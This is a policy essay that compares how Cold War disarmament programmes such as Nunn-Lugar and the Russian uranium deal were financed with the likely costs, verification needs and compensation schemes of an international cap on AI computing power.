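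Libya declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent in 2004, after giving up its weapons programmes. It agreed to let the United States help pay for the destruction, then cancelled the contract in 2007 because it disliked the terms on liability, financing and ownership of the plant. Russia had accepted similar liability terms when it was desperate for money, but Libya had oil revenue and could refuse. Libya began destroying the agent itself in 2010, but civil war interrupted the work a few months later. The new government found more weapons that Muammar Gaddafi had never declared. Libya finished destroying the mustard agent in 2014 with American and German help, and the last precursor chemicals left for Germany two years later.

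The threat of American air strikes made Syria agree to give up its chemical weapons in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Its government said it could not pay, so other countries supplied ships, escorts and destruction plants. Their money made it possible to remove the roughly 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals quickly, by June 2014. The American ship *Cape Ray* neutralised some 600 tonnes at sea.

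Syria had not declared all its chemical weapons. In May 2026, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, confirmed that they had found dozens from the time of Bashar al-Assad, whose government fell in December 2024. The new authorities have destroyed just over half of them, according to a letter from arms control experts reproduced in *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026). The experts also warn that the United States had not paid the $17 million it owed the organisation for 2026, almost a fifth of the OPCW's budget. Donors can pay to destroy all the weapons a government declares, but finding undeclared ones requires inspectors who are still working years later.

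### Uranium that utilities would buy

The fuel plant at Krasnoyarsk stood idle because the United States had paid to destroy something that Russia could sell. The uranium agreement of February 1993 avoided this mistake by arranging for Russia to sell its weapons uranium. The American company USEC bought the uranium in diluted form and resold it to electric utilities. USEC began as a government corporation and became private in 1998.

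The agreement covered 500 tonnes of weapons uranium over 20 years. Each kilogram made about 30 kilograms of reactor material, which the first contract priced at $780 per kilogram. At that price, a kilogram of the weapons uranium was worth about $24,000 and all 500 tonnes about $12 billion. Kazakhstan received roughly twice as much per kilogram in Project Sapphire, when the United States was in a hurry and was not buying for resale.

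The last shipment reached the United States in December 2013. By then Russia had delivered more than 14,000 tonnes of reactor material and earned about $17 billion, nearly twice what Congress had authorised for CTR through 2012. For much of that time the fuel produced about a tenth of America's electricity. Utilities and their customers paid most of the bill, and Congress didn't have to debate a new foreign aid request every year.

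Paying for disarmament through a market also made the agreement vulnerable to falling prices and trade disputes. When fuel prices fell, USEC could buy or make reactor fuel elsewhere for less than the agreement's fixed price. American trade restrictions limited what Russia could sell directly. USEC paid Russia only for enrichment and was supposed to return an equivalent amount of natural uranium, which Russia then had trouble selling. Russia suspended deliveries over this in 1998. To restart them, the US government bought the natural uranium from two years' deliveries for $325 million, and Western companies agreed to buy much of the rest. In 2002 the two sides tied the price to the market.

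The agreement also gave USEC, a producer of reactor fuel, control over imports from its main competitor. A company in that position has good commercial reasons to buy less or pay less, regardless of its government's security goals.

Russia could have cheated by delivering ordinary reactor uranium and keeping the weapons material. American monitors therefore visited the Russian plants, and instruments on the pipes measured the uranium as it was diluted. Unlike CTR, the agreement also let Russian monitors visit American plants to confirm that the material went into civilian fuel.

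It is doubtful that the sales led Russia to dismantle any warheads, since it was already doing so without help. But they gave Russia a strong reason to dilute the uranium rather than keep it for new weapons. Re-enriching diluted uranium takes an enrichment plant and a good deal of work, so the sale was harder to reverse than storing the metal under guard, as at Mayak.

### The G8 Global Partnership

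By 2002 the United States wanted other rich countries to pay more of the cost of cleaning up what remained of the Soviet weapons programs. At Kananaskis in Canada that June, the leaders of the G8 (seven large Western economies and Russia) set a goal of raising $20 billion over ten years, with up to half coming from the United States. The money was for destroying chemical weapons, dismantling old submarines, disposing of nuclear material and employing former weapons scientists.

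The other pledges came to about $6 billion at the exchange rates of the time, short of $10 billion. Germany offered up to $1.5 billion, Britain up to $750 million, France €750 million, Italy and the European Union €1 billion each, Canada C$1 billion and Japan $200 million. Russia, the recipient, also promised $2 billion for work on its own territory, and counting that brings the total to about $8 billion.

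The American pledge added little new money. It was for up to $10 billion over ten years, or at most $1 billion a year, and the Defense, Energy and State Departments were already spending close to that, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States broadly kept its promise by maintaining its existing spending, with about $1 billion authorised for fiscal 2012. The European, Canadian and Japanese pledges were a larger increase, because these governments had spent comparatively little before.

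Payments from the other donors came slowly. Eighteen months after the summit, $69 million had arrived from six countries for Shchuch'ye, where the Pentagon expected to spend more than $880 million itself. Each donor had to negotiate legal terms with Russia, choose a project and hire contractors, as the Pentagon had done ten years earlier. The partnership had no common fund, so nobody could make a donor pay what it had pledged or move money from a stalled project to one that was ready.

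Donors could at least choose work that mattered to them. Norway and Japan worked on submarines, and Germany on chemical weapons. Russia also preferred these two kinds of work, while many Americans worried more about guarding nuclear material. Because the projects were voluntary, donors funded work that both they and Russia wanted done. The Multilateral Fund, by contrast, can require a national plan that covers every use of a chemical, because its recipients have all accepted the same timetable.

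In 2011 the members agreed to continue the partnership beyond its first ten years and to work outside the former Soviet Union.

### The designs compared with CTR

| Scheme | Who set the price | Resale value of the asset | Main protection against gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | Committee with equal numbers of donors and recipients, using incremental cost and a ceiling per kilogram | Little for banned chemicals; converted factories keep earning | Cut-off date for eligible factories, and independent checks before each instalment |
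| Chemical weapons destruction | Donors' cost estimates and contracts | None | Declared stockpiles and international inspection, which missed hidden weapons |
| Uranium purchase | Negotiated between the two sides, later tied to the market | High, as reactor fuel | Monitors and instruments where Russia diluted the uranium |
| G8 Global Partnership | Each donor, project by project | Mostly none; some scrap from submarines | Each donor's own contracts and site visits |
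| CTR | Pentagon budgets and contracts, within limits set by Congress | Scrap metal, and rocket fuel that Russia could sell | Treaty lists of weapons, aid in kind, and payment after inspection at the shipyards |

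## What a compute cap would require to be decommissioned, and what that would cost

No compute cap is in force, and neither the United States nor China has announced talks on one. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. In the week of the meeting, the US Commerce Department further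 restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

The cost of a cap depends on which of several proposals governments might adopt. Most of the proposals would leave the chips intact.

### Limits on training runs and on clusters

Developers create an AI model by training it, which takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. Inference means running the finished model for users. A cap can limit the total operations in one training run. It can also limit the size of a cluster, a group of linked chips, by how many operations it can do per second. The two are connected:

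operations in a run = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

The usual unit for clusters is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one H100 chip made by the American company Nvidia. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second in a standard 16-bit number format. It is twice as fast in an 8-bit format, but a training run uses perhaps half of that speed, so 10^15 useful operations a second is a fair if slightly optimistic figure. Clusters of different sizes would then need this long:

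| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | 4 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI, and four of these set numerical limits. All four date from 2025. They are Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The cluster limits of Miotti and Aguirre are in operations per second, converted here to H100-equivalents:

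| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Bans clusters above | Licenses or monitors above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations | – | 10^22 operations, or 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 operations | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 operations | About 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10^25 operations, or about 100 H100-equivalents |
| Aguirre | 10^27 operations | About 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10^25 operations, or about 1,000 H100-equivalents |

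The lowest of the four compute limits on training is a thousandth of the highest. Only the lowest would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

A limit on training runs doesn't require anyone to give up a chip, because an owner can comply by not starting the run. A limit on cluster size does affect the hardware. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200s by December 2025. These are newer and faster than the H100, so the site would exceed both cluster limits in the table. Its owner would have to divide the chips into separate groups or move some elsewhere, but could keep them all. However, *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) warns that developers may learn to train dangerous models across many small clusters, and governments would then have to lower the permitted size.

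Koopmanschap and Barten's table of policies does not include the general scrapping of working chips. They mention dismantling only as one way to deal with hidden clusters that inspectors find. Four of the eight proposals include kill switches that would let an authority disable chips remotely. START I required even empty silos to be destroyed, but a data centre can stay open if inspectors can tell what it is doing.

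### What happens to existing chips in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to halt progress towards AI that is much more capable than humans, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead their proposed treaty, and each would have a veto. Besides the ban at 10^24 operations, the treaty would ban further training of existing models beyond 10^23 operations. Any run above 10^22 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that developers had already trained above the main limit by mid-2025.

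The hardware rules cover every cluster with more speed or memory than 16 H100s. A single rack of Nvidia's newest chips exceeds that limit, and so do three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find all such clusters on its territory, list the chips with their serial numbers where possible, and bring them into declared sites. Owners could not split up a cluster to escape the rule. Governments would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip.

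The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise. Sixteen would need two years to reach the banned level of training, and very few private individuals own that many. A lower limit would catch more cheating but would also require searching for smaller groups of chips.

For most chips, "consolidation" would change little. Large data centres would stay where they are under the same owners, with inspectors and cameras added. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into larger sites, and their owners would use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

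The timetable is inconsistent. The treaty text gives 120 days for all covered clusters, but an appendix has governments monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100, and the rest only by the second year. The slower schedule is more believable, because the smallest clusters are hard to find and the relocated chips need somewhere to go. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on the economics of data centres (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to operation in the United States and 42 in Germany. Unless existing sites have spare room, 120 days is far too short.

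Under the treaty, a broken or surplus chip also counts as a working one until the treaty's technical body has overseen its destruction by an approved method and received a certificate. Owners may not sell the parts without permission. These rules are meant to stop someone from reporting chips as scrap, repairing them and building a cluster outside the monitored sites. START I treated launchers in much the same way.

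If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. Barnett calls this a last resort because it would end the income from inference and make restraint much more expensive.

Scher and colleagues considered the objection that their plan is too lenient. They would keep the chips because they think this is politically more realistic and because it preserves the benefits of AI services people already use. It also gives countries a reason to join, since outsiders would lose the right to buy chips. In return they accept a shorter breakout time, which is how long a country needs to build a dangerous AI system after it decides to break the rules. If governments had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. With the chips intact, it could start training as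 soon as it expelled the inspectors. Using 100,000 H100s, it would pass the legal limit within three hours, though a training run a thousand times that limit would still take about four months.

They are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough. That optimism is least convincing for hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. A site a tenth of that size has rooftop chillers like those of a hospital or hotel. Even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection if someone is actively concealing it. Scrapping the declared chips would lengthen the breakout time for a government that cheats openly, but would not affect undeclared chips.

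### The price of the chips

A cap has four possible costs: destroying or moving the chips, the market value of the chips themselves, the income their owner loses, and monitoring. How much of each arises depends on what happens to the data centre:

| | Stays in use under inspection | Switched off | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction or removal | Small clusters have to move | None | Supervised destruction |
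| Market value | Owner keeps the chips | Owner keeps them, but they age unused | Owner loses all of it |
| Income | Owner loses what banned training would have earned | Owner loses all of it | Owner loses all of it |
| Monitoring | For as long as the cap lasts | For as long as the chips exist | Ends with the certificate |

The market value is the easiest to estimate. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, or $31,250 each. At that price, a cluster of 100,000 was worth about $3.1 billion. The $8.79 billion that Congress authorised for CTR from fiscal 1992 to 2012 would buy about 281,000 chips, enough for almost three clusters of that size. The Pentagon paid a Russian shipyard about $6 million to take apart a missile submarine, which would buy about 192 chips.

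The world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. At $31,250 each, they would be worth $631 billion, and the whole CTR budget would buy 1.4 percent of them. Using one price is crude because some of the chips are older and weaker than an H100 while some newer ones cost more, and prices may have changed since 2025. If the average chip is worth half as much, the total is about $316 billion, and if it is worth twice as much, $1.26 trillion. In either case, the CTR budget would buy less than 3 percent of the chips.

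The true figure is probably above $631 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the largest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on AI clusters in 2026, and the world to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres. This spending includes buildings and power equipment, but chips and other computing hardware make up most of the cost. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, according to the news agency Xinhua, and at that rate it takes in as much in a week as Congress authorised for CTR in 21 years.

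### Income lost and upkeep saved

A chip's market price is only a rough guide to what its owner would lose. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a data centre that draws 100 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 H100s. The site earns nearly $200 million a month once fully running if it is filled with chips from Blackwell, a newer Nvidia generation. They value an American site at roughly $10 billion over twelve years. They stress that the model depends on contestable assumptions, and their paper argues for building more data centres in democracies. Even so, one site that is no longer large enough for the most advanced training is apparently worth more to its owner than everything Congress authorised for CTR through 2012.

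Closing such a site saves its owner very little. In the model's baseline, electricity comes to less than 5 percent of revenue, so an owner who switches everything off loses nearly $200 million a month in revenue and saves less than $10 million on power. The owner also saves something on staff and repairs, but still has to repay any loans taken out to buy the chips.

A retired missile earned Russia nothing and needed guards, maintenance and safe storage for its fuel. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that giving up AI is different from giving up weapons. Weapons spending is a matter of "guns versus butter", they write, so a country that disarms can spend the money on housing or health care instead. They expect AI's civilian uses to be even more important than its military ones, so a country that gave it up would lose new medicines, inventions and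 wealth. They conclude that AI disarmament is a "nonstarter" and that the United States and China should develop the technology together.

The contrast holds, with qualifications on both sides. Russia's savings from disarmament were modest, especially for submarines that were already rusting in harbour. A compute cap need not end the civilian use of AI. Under the draft treaty, the owner of a data centre could still sell access to existing models. It would lose the income from training new ones, and perhaps some income from inference, since chips once used for training would come onto the rental market and push prices down.

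The largest loss would be the models that a cap stops people from training. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up useful AI capabilities and the United States' technological lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. Nobody can reliably price the inventions that those models might have made, so any estimate based on data centres alone leaves out the loss that Goldstein and Salib care about most.

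In the earlier model of subsidies, an owner accepts a payment S only if it covers C − b, the cost of compliance less the owner's benefit from it. For an old missile, C was mostly demolition, and b included the upkeep saved. For a data centre that has to close, C includes billions of dollars in lost income, and b includes hardly any savings. The remaining benefit is safety, which everyone shares, while the company that owns the chips bears the cost. Russia's government owned its missiles, so the demolition costs and the upkeep savings both fell within its own budget.

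Compensating an owner for both the market value of the chips and the lost income would largely mean paying twice for the same thing, because a buyer pays $31,250 for a chip based on what it is expected to earn. The market price would be enough if the owner could spend it on new chips and carry on as before, but then the cap would have achieved nothing.

Stopping a data centre before it opens is far cheaper than closing it later. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay to a new American site costs the owner only about $550 million, because most of the income is delayed rather than lost and the chips usually arrive at the end of construction. Shutting a working site for a year would lose the owner up to $2.4 billion in revenue while the chips aged.

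### Destruction, removal and monitoring

Destroying chips should be cheap compared with their value, since they contain no toxic propellant or spent nuclear fuel. If removing, escorting and shredding each chip cost $1,000, which is probably an overestimate, destroying 100,000 chips would cost $100 million, about 3 percent of what they were worth in 2025. Demolishing a Delta I submarine cost at least six times what the scrap would fetch.

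Monitoring costs less per year than closing data centres, but it lasts as long as the cap. The draft treaty provides for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work to check the owner's description. It compares these measures with the American nuclear regulator's practice of placing two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

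That precedent allows a rough estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 study that estimated there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Many of those do no AI work, but the study probably missed some in China. Two inspectors at each site would mean 670 to 2,650 people. If each cost $250,000 a year, including travel and support, the total would be between $170 million and $660 million a year. CTR's authorisations averaged about $419 million a year, so monitoring is the one large cost of a cap that a programme of CTR's size might cover.

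The estimate assumes that governments have first moved the small clusters into big sites. The same study counted 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the power that 100 H100s need, and two inspectors at each would mean 20,000 to 60,000 people. The estimate also assumes that the United States and China would trust a shared team. If each insisted on its own, the number of inspectors would double, and the cameras and measuring equipment would cost extra.

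Better technology might eventually reduce the need for people. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop on-chip devices that could report how the chips are used reliably enough for a treaty. Existing chips would then need refitting, which might take another year or two.

### Waiting for the chips to wear out

AI chips usually last only a few years. If the price of a $3.1 billion cluster fell evenly to zero over four years, it would be worth $2.3 billion after one year and $1.6 billion after two. A government that wanted to buy it out could therefore halve the price by waiting two years, and would pay nothing after four. Soviet missiles were different because somebody still had to pay for their safe disposal as they aged.

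Waiting for old chips to wear out only works if their owner does not replace them. At the current pace of construction, the world would have many more chips after two years of waiting. Waiting is therefore an alternative to paying only if new production is limited. The draft treaty allows the United States and China to set a limit high enough to replace ageing chips and permit "modest expansion". A complete halt to production would shrink the stock to almost nothing in a few years, without anyone having to destroy chips. Scher and colleagues mention this option but prefer to keep the factories open, because new chips would have safe and valuable uses.

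Old chips may also become more dangerous as they become cheaper. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better training methods have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, 10,000 chips could do what 90,000 could do at the start, although their market price had halved. Barnett cites estimates as high as a factor of 60 a year. The draft treaty restricts AI research largely for this reason. If those restrictions failed, it would be risky to leave old chips in place, even if they were no longer worth buying.

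### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's figures, as Koopmanschap and Barten report them, divide the world's stock into three groups. The last column applies the 2025 price of an H100 to every chip:

| Owner | Chips, millions | Share | Value at $31,250 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI could identify | 15.7 | 78% | $491 billion |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 | 6% | $35 billion |
| Smaller companies and unknown owners | 3.36 | 17% | $105 billion |

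Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. The large sites that Epoch AI has identified hold only 15 percent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the third group, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

AI computing power is highly concentrated. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's total. The United States hosted about 75 percent of the most powerful AI computing in 2025, and the European Union less than 5 percent. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large AI site in operation.

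Most of the hardware that a compute cap would affect belongs to some of the richest companies in the world, in the richest country. In 1991, by contrast, a state that could not pay its officers owned thousands of weapons it no longer needed. Poorer countries have few chips to give up, and a cap would mainly keep them from building data centres they might have wanted later.

China's role would be closest to Russia's, as the other large power whose compliance matters most. Its 1.12 million chips would cost about $35 billion at the H100 price, four times CTR's total through 2012. The real value might be lower, because many Chinese chips are weaker than an H100. It could also be higher, since Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have been smuggled into China, and nobody outside the country knows how many of those are included in the 1.12 million. The Chinese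 government also doesn't seem eager for American hardware. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that American rules allow them to buy, as China tries to build its own.

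## How a subsidy for giving up compute could work, and where it would fail

Proposals for capping AI computing power contain little about compensating chip owners. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers the subject in one paragraph of an appendix. Governments could buy chips outright and put them in monitored sites, or let owners keep their chips and encourage them to move the chips there, for example with subsidised electricity. They could also buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for use in a secret cluster.

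The offer is aimed at owners of small clusters. Scher and colleagues rate compensation as very useful for bringing in clusters of 16 to 100 H100s and somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000, but they don't rely on it for larger ones. Governments can find a large data centre without its owner's help, and it would usually stay where it is. Cheap electricity would probably do little to persuade the owner anyway, since power costs so little compared with what a data centre earns.

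*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, suggests a more ambitious scheme in which governments would buy out the companies involved and pay anyone who hands in unaccounted-for chips, "perhaps with a big mark-up".

Work on AI treaties more often discusses benefit sharing, which gives states access to useful technology in return for joining. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already help their members with peaceful uses of chemistry and nuclear energy. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests making access to AI technology or computing power conditional on taking part. Some proposals also penalize states that stay out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes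 one in which certified states would restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

Benefit sharing suits a country that has few chips and wants to use AI, but it does much less for an owner who has to give up hardware worth billions of dollars. Even the simpler problem of sharing benefits with countries that have few chips is unsolved, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists global benefit sharing among its open research questions.

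### Paying researchers whose work is banned

A cap could also put people out of work. The draft treaty bans research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical. They cite the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which grew out of Nunn-Lugar, as a precedent for keeping such people employed and keeping track of them. A related draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies also mentions the center.

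The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the Moscow centre in 1992, and a sister centre in Kyiv followed. The centres were meant to stop impoverished weapons scientists from selling their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. By 1996 the average worker in one of Russia's main nuclear weapons institutes earned about $30 a month and had not been paid for five months, according to *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* (Weiner, 2011).

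The centres paid scientists for civilian research, such as work on cancer drugs or reactor safety. A team sent a proposal through its institute to its government, which had to approve it and confirm that the senior members were weapons experts. American officials then checked proposals for scientific merit and military uses. They rejected one for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads. They also aimed to reject teams in which fewer than half the scientists were senior weapons experts.

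The money went straight into the scientists' personal bank accounts, which kept officials from taking a share of their wages, though GAO found in 2000 that the Moscow centre still paid Russian value-added tax on equipment. GAO reported in 2001 that senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4 a day. The institute received no more than 10 percent of a project's cost for overheads.

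This was cheap. By March 2001, the State Department had selected projects employing about 9,700 senior scientists, at a cost of $133.9 million. That is about $14,000 each over six years, including equipment and the pay of junior staff. But the money bought only part of the scientists' time. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists worked on American-funded projects for four and a half months or less, and the auditors had no right to ask what the scientists did for the rest of the year. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry never sent in a proposal, so the programme could not reach their staff.

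Ball and Gerber surveyed more than 600 scientists at 20 institutes for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* to try to measure whether the grants worked. According to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's account of a lecture by Ball, 12 percent of those who had received a Western grant said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, compared with 25 percent of the rest. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Scientists who applied for Western grants may already have been less drawn to those countries. The nuclear ministry also kept the researchers out of its institutes, and the science centre programme itself paid for the survey.

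The centres and similar American programmes were much worse at creating permanent jobs. They "engaged" tens of thousands of experts but never created more than a few thousand jobs, according to the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*. Counting engaged scientists was easier, but it led the programmes to favour younger staff who expected to stay in the weapons institutes and so posed little risk. The Energy Department's programme claimed 2,790 long-term jobs, but GAO found that it had relied on companies and institutes to report the figure honestly. By 2008 the United States had spent more than $1.2 billion on these efforts. Weiner still counts it as a success that some scientists had an income in the worst years mostly because of this money.

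AI researchers would be far more expensive. If 5,000 of them each needed $500,000 a year, an illustrative figure, the total would be $2.5 billion a year, or about six times CTR's average annual authorisation. Most would probably find other well-paid work without help, so a government could concentrate on the few hundred whose knowledge matters most. It would need to employ them full time, because a part-time grant would leave them months for other work. As with the satellite rocket, some of the work it funded might help a banned project, because research on making AI safer often involves studying how to train it.

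### The United States and China

As in the earlier inequality for missiles, the subsidy S must be at least the owner's cost C minus the owner's own benefit b, and at most the payer's benefit B. Unlike under Nunn-Lugar, each side of a cap agreed between two great powers benefits from the other's restraint. Some of b therefore comes from the rival's compliance, and both may want the deal without any payment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest.

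If a payment is necessary, it may have to go to the richer country. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States has more to lose by stopping. The laggard could then offer concessions to bring the leader in, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests. With invented numbers, the bargain might look like this:

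| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit from its own restraint | 4 | 4 |
| Benefit from the other's restraint | 8 | 8 |
| Cost of complying | 13 | 10 |
| Net result without a payment | −1 | +2 |

The leader refuses unless it is paid at least 1, and the laggard can afford to pay up to 2. In practice, China would be unlikely to pay the United States, and Congress would be even less likely to pay China. Members of Congress who worried that Russia would spend its savings on missiles would have a stronger case against paying China, which is building its own chip industry.

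Money could still help a cap last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which the follower starts six months behind. Both sides stop advancing but keep adding computing power, so the time a secret project would need to catch up with the frozen leader falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. As that time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months.

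Gan's example has no side payments, but they are easy to add. Each country values cooperation at 2.5, a successful secret breakout at 3.2 and having no agreement at 1.0, in abstract units. Monitoring costs 27 units for each detection per month that it can be expected to produce. The shortest response time at which the agreement survives is then

27 × ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / (2.5 − 1.0) = 6.9 months

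Suppose the leader pays the follower 0.2, about 13 percent of what the leader gains from the agreement. Cooperation is now worth 2.7 to the follower and 2.3 to the leader, so the limit becomes

27 × ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.7 − 1.0)] / (2.3 − 1.0) = 5.4 months

The follower's catch-up time doesn't fall that low until about month 26, so the payment adds roughly seven months. If the leader pays more than about 0.24, it becomes the one tempted to cheat. The calculation also assumes that the follower loses the money if it breaks out. Money paid in advance would not deter it, just as paying for the store at Mayak first gave Russia no reason to accept monitoring later.

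These payoffs are illustrative, and the results are sensitive to them. In a version of Gan's model with a lower risk of catastrophe, the agreement lasts only a few days at the same monitoring cost. But the model suggests better uses for money than buying Chinese chips. The two countries could share the cost of monitoring, or the leader could pay for the follower's safety research. Gan estimates that if the follower matched the leader's safety research, and inspectors could verify this, the pause could last until month 25.5. The leader would also benefit directly from the research it paid for.

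### The two powers and smaller states

A small state with a few data centres contributes little to the total risk, so the safety benefit it gets from its own restraint, b, is low. But if it stays outside the cap, a developer could train a banned model there, so the benefit of its membership to the United States and China, B, is high. That leaves room for a payment. This is the pair most like Nunn-Lugar, although some of the likely recipients are rich. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes American AI partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as possible prototypes for later ones, and neither country needs help paying to move a few thousand chips.

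Both would still need new chips, however, because their current ones wear out within a few years. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would restrict outsiders' access to the most advanced chips. A state that cannot replace its chips gives up much less by joining, so the threat of restriction lowers C while the offer of access raises S. Scher and colleagues similarly combine offers and threats: members would receive security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions as a stronger tool.

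The subsidy works only if the United States and China act together. CSET notes that China is expanding its own chip production and its cloud services abroad. If the two countries compete for customers, a small state can take the better offer and refuse inspection.

Small states would also have a reason to hold out for more, as Ukraine did. A fixed formula, like the Multilateral Fund's price per kilogram, would remove most of that incentive. The payers would have to keep their promises for decades. The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* lists continuing to enforce benefit-sharing promises as one of the challenges AI agreements would face.

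### A government and its own companies

A company shares the safety benefit with everyone else, so its b is close to zero and it would want compensation for almost all of C. But part of that cost is the fear of falling behind its rivals, and a rule that binds all of them removes that part. The effect could be large. In the calibration of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, and a common rule would lengthen this to 69 months. A government that bargained with the companies one at a time would probably overpay, because each would charge for the advantage its rivals might gain.

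A government can also order its own companies to comply, which the United States could never do to Russia. The American government may then have to pay them, because the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars it from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Scher and colleagues mention that the government could centralise chips by taking them through eminent domain, its power of compulsory purchase, and compensating the owners.

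A law that restricts what companies do with their own chips is a less certain case. According to Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, American courts first ask whether such a rule removes all economically beneficial use of the property. If some value remains, they consider how much the owner has lost, whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations about the investment, and how closely it resembles a seizure. Under these tests, a company would probably have a weak claim to compensation if it could still sell access to existing models, but a much stronger one if it had to switch everything off.

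It is also unclear how much the government would owe for chips it destroys, because it would not be using them. Merrill, in *The Meaning of "Taken for Public Use"*, argues that compensation is due when the government takes property to use as a building block in a project. On that reading, the government might owe more for chips it moves into a public computing centre than for chips it shreds as a hazard. *TakeTok*, an article about banning foreign apps, finds little case law on whether the Takings Clause requires compensation for bans or forced sales. Musser adds that the government can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying.

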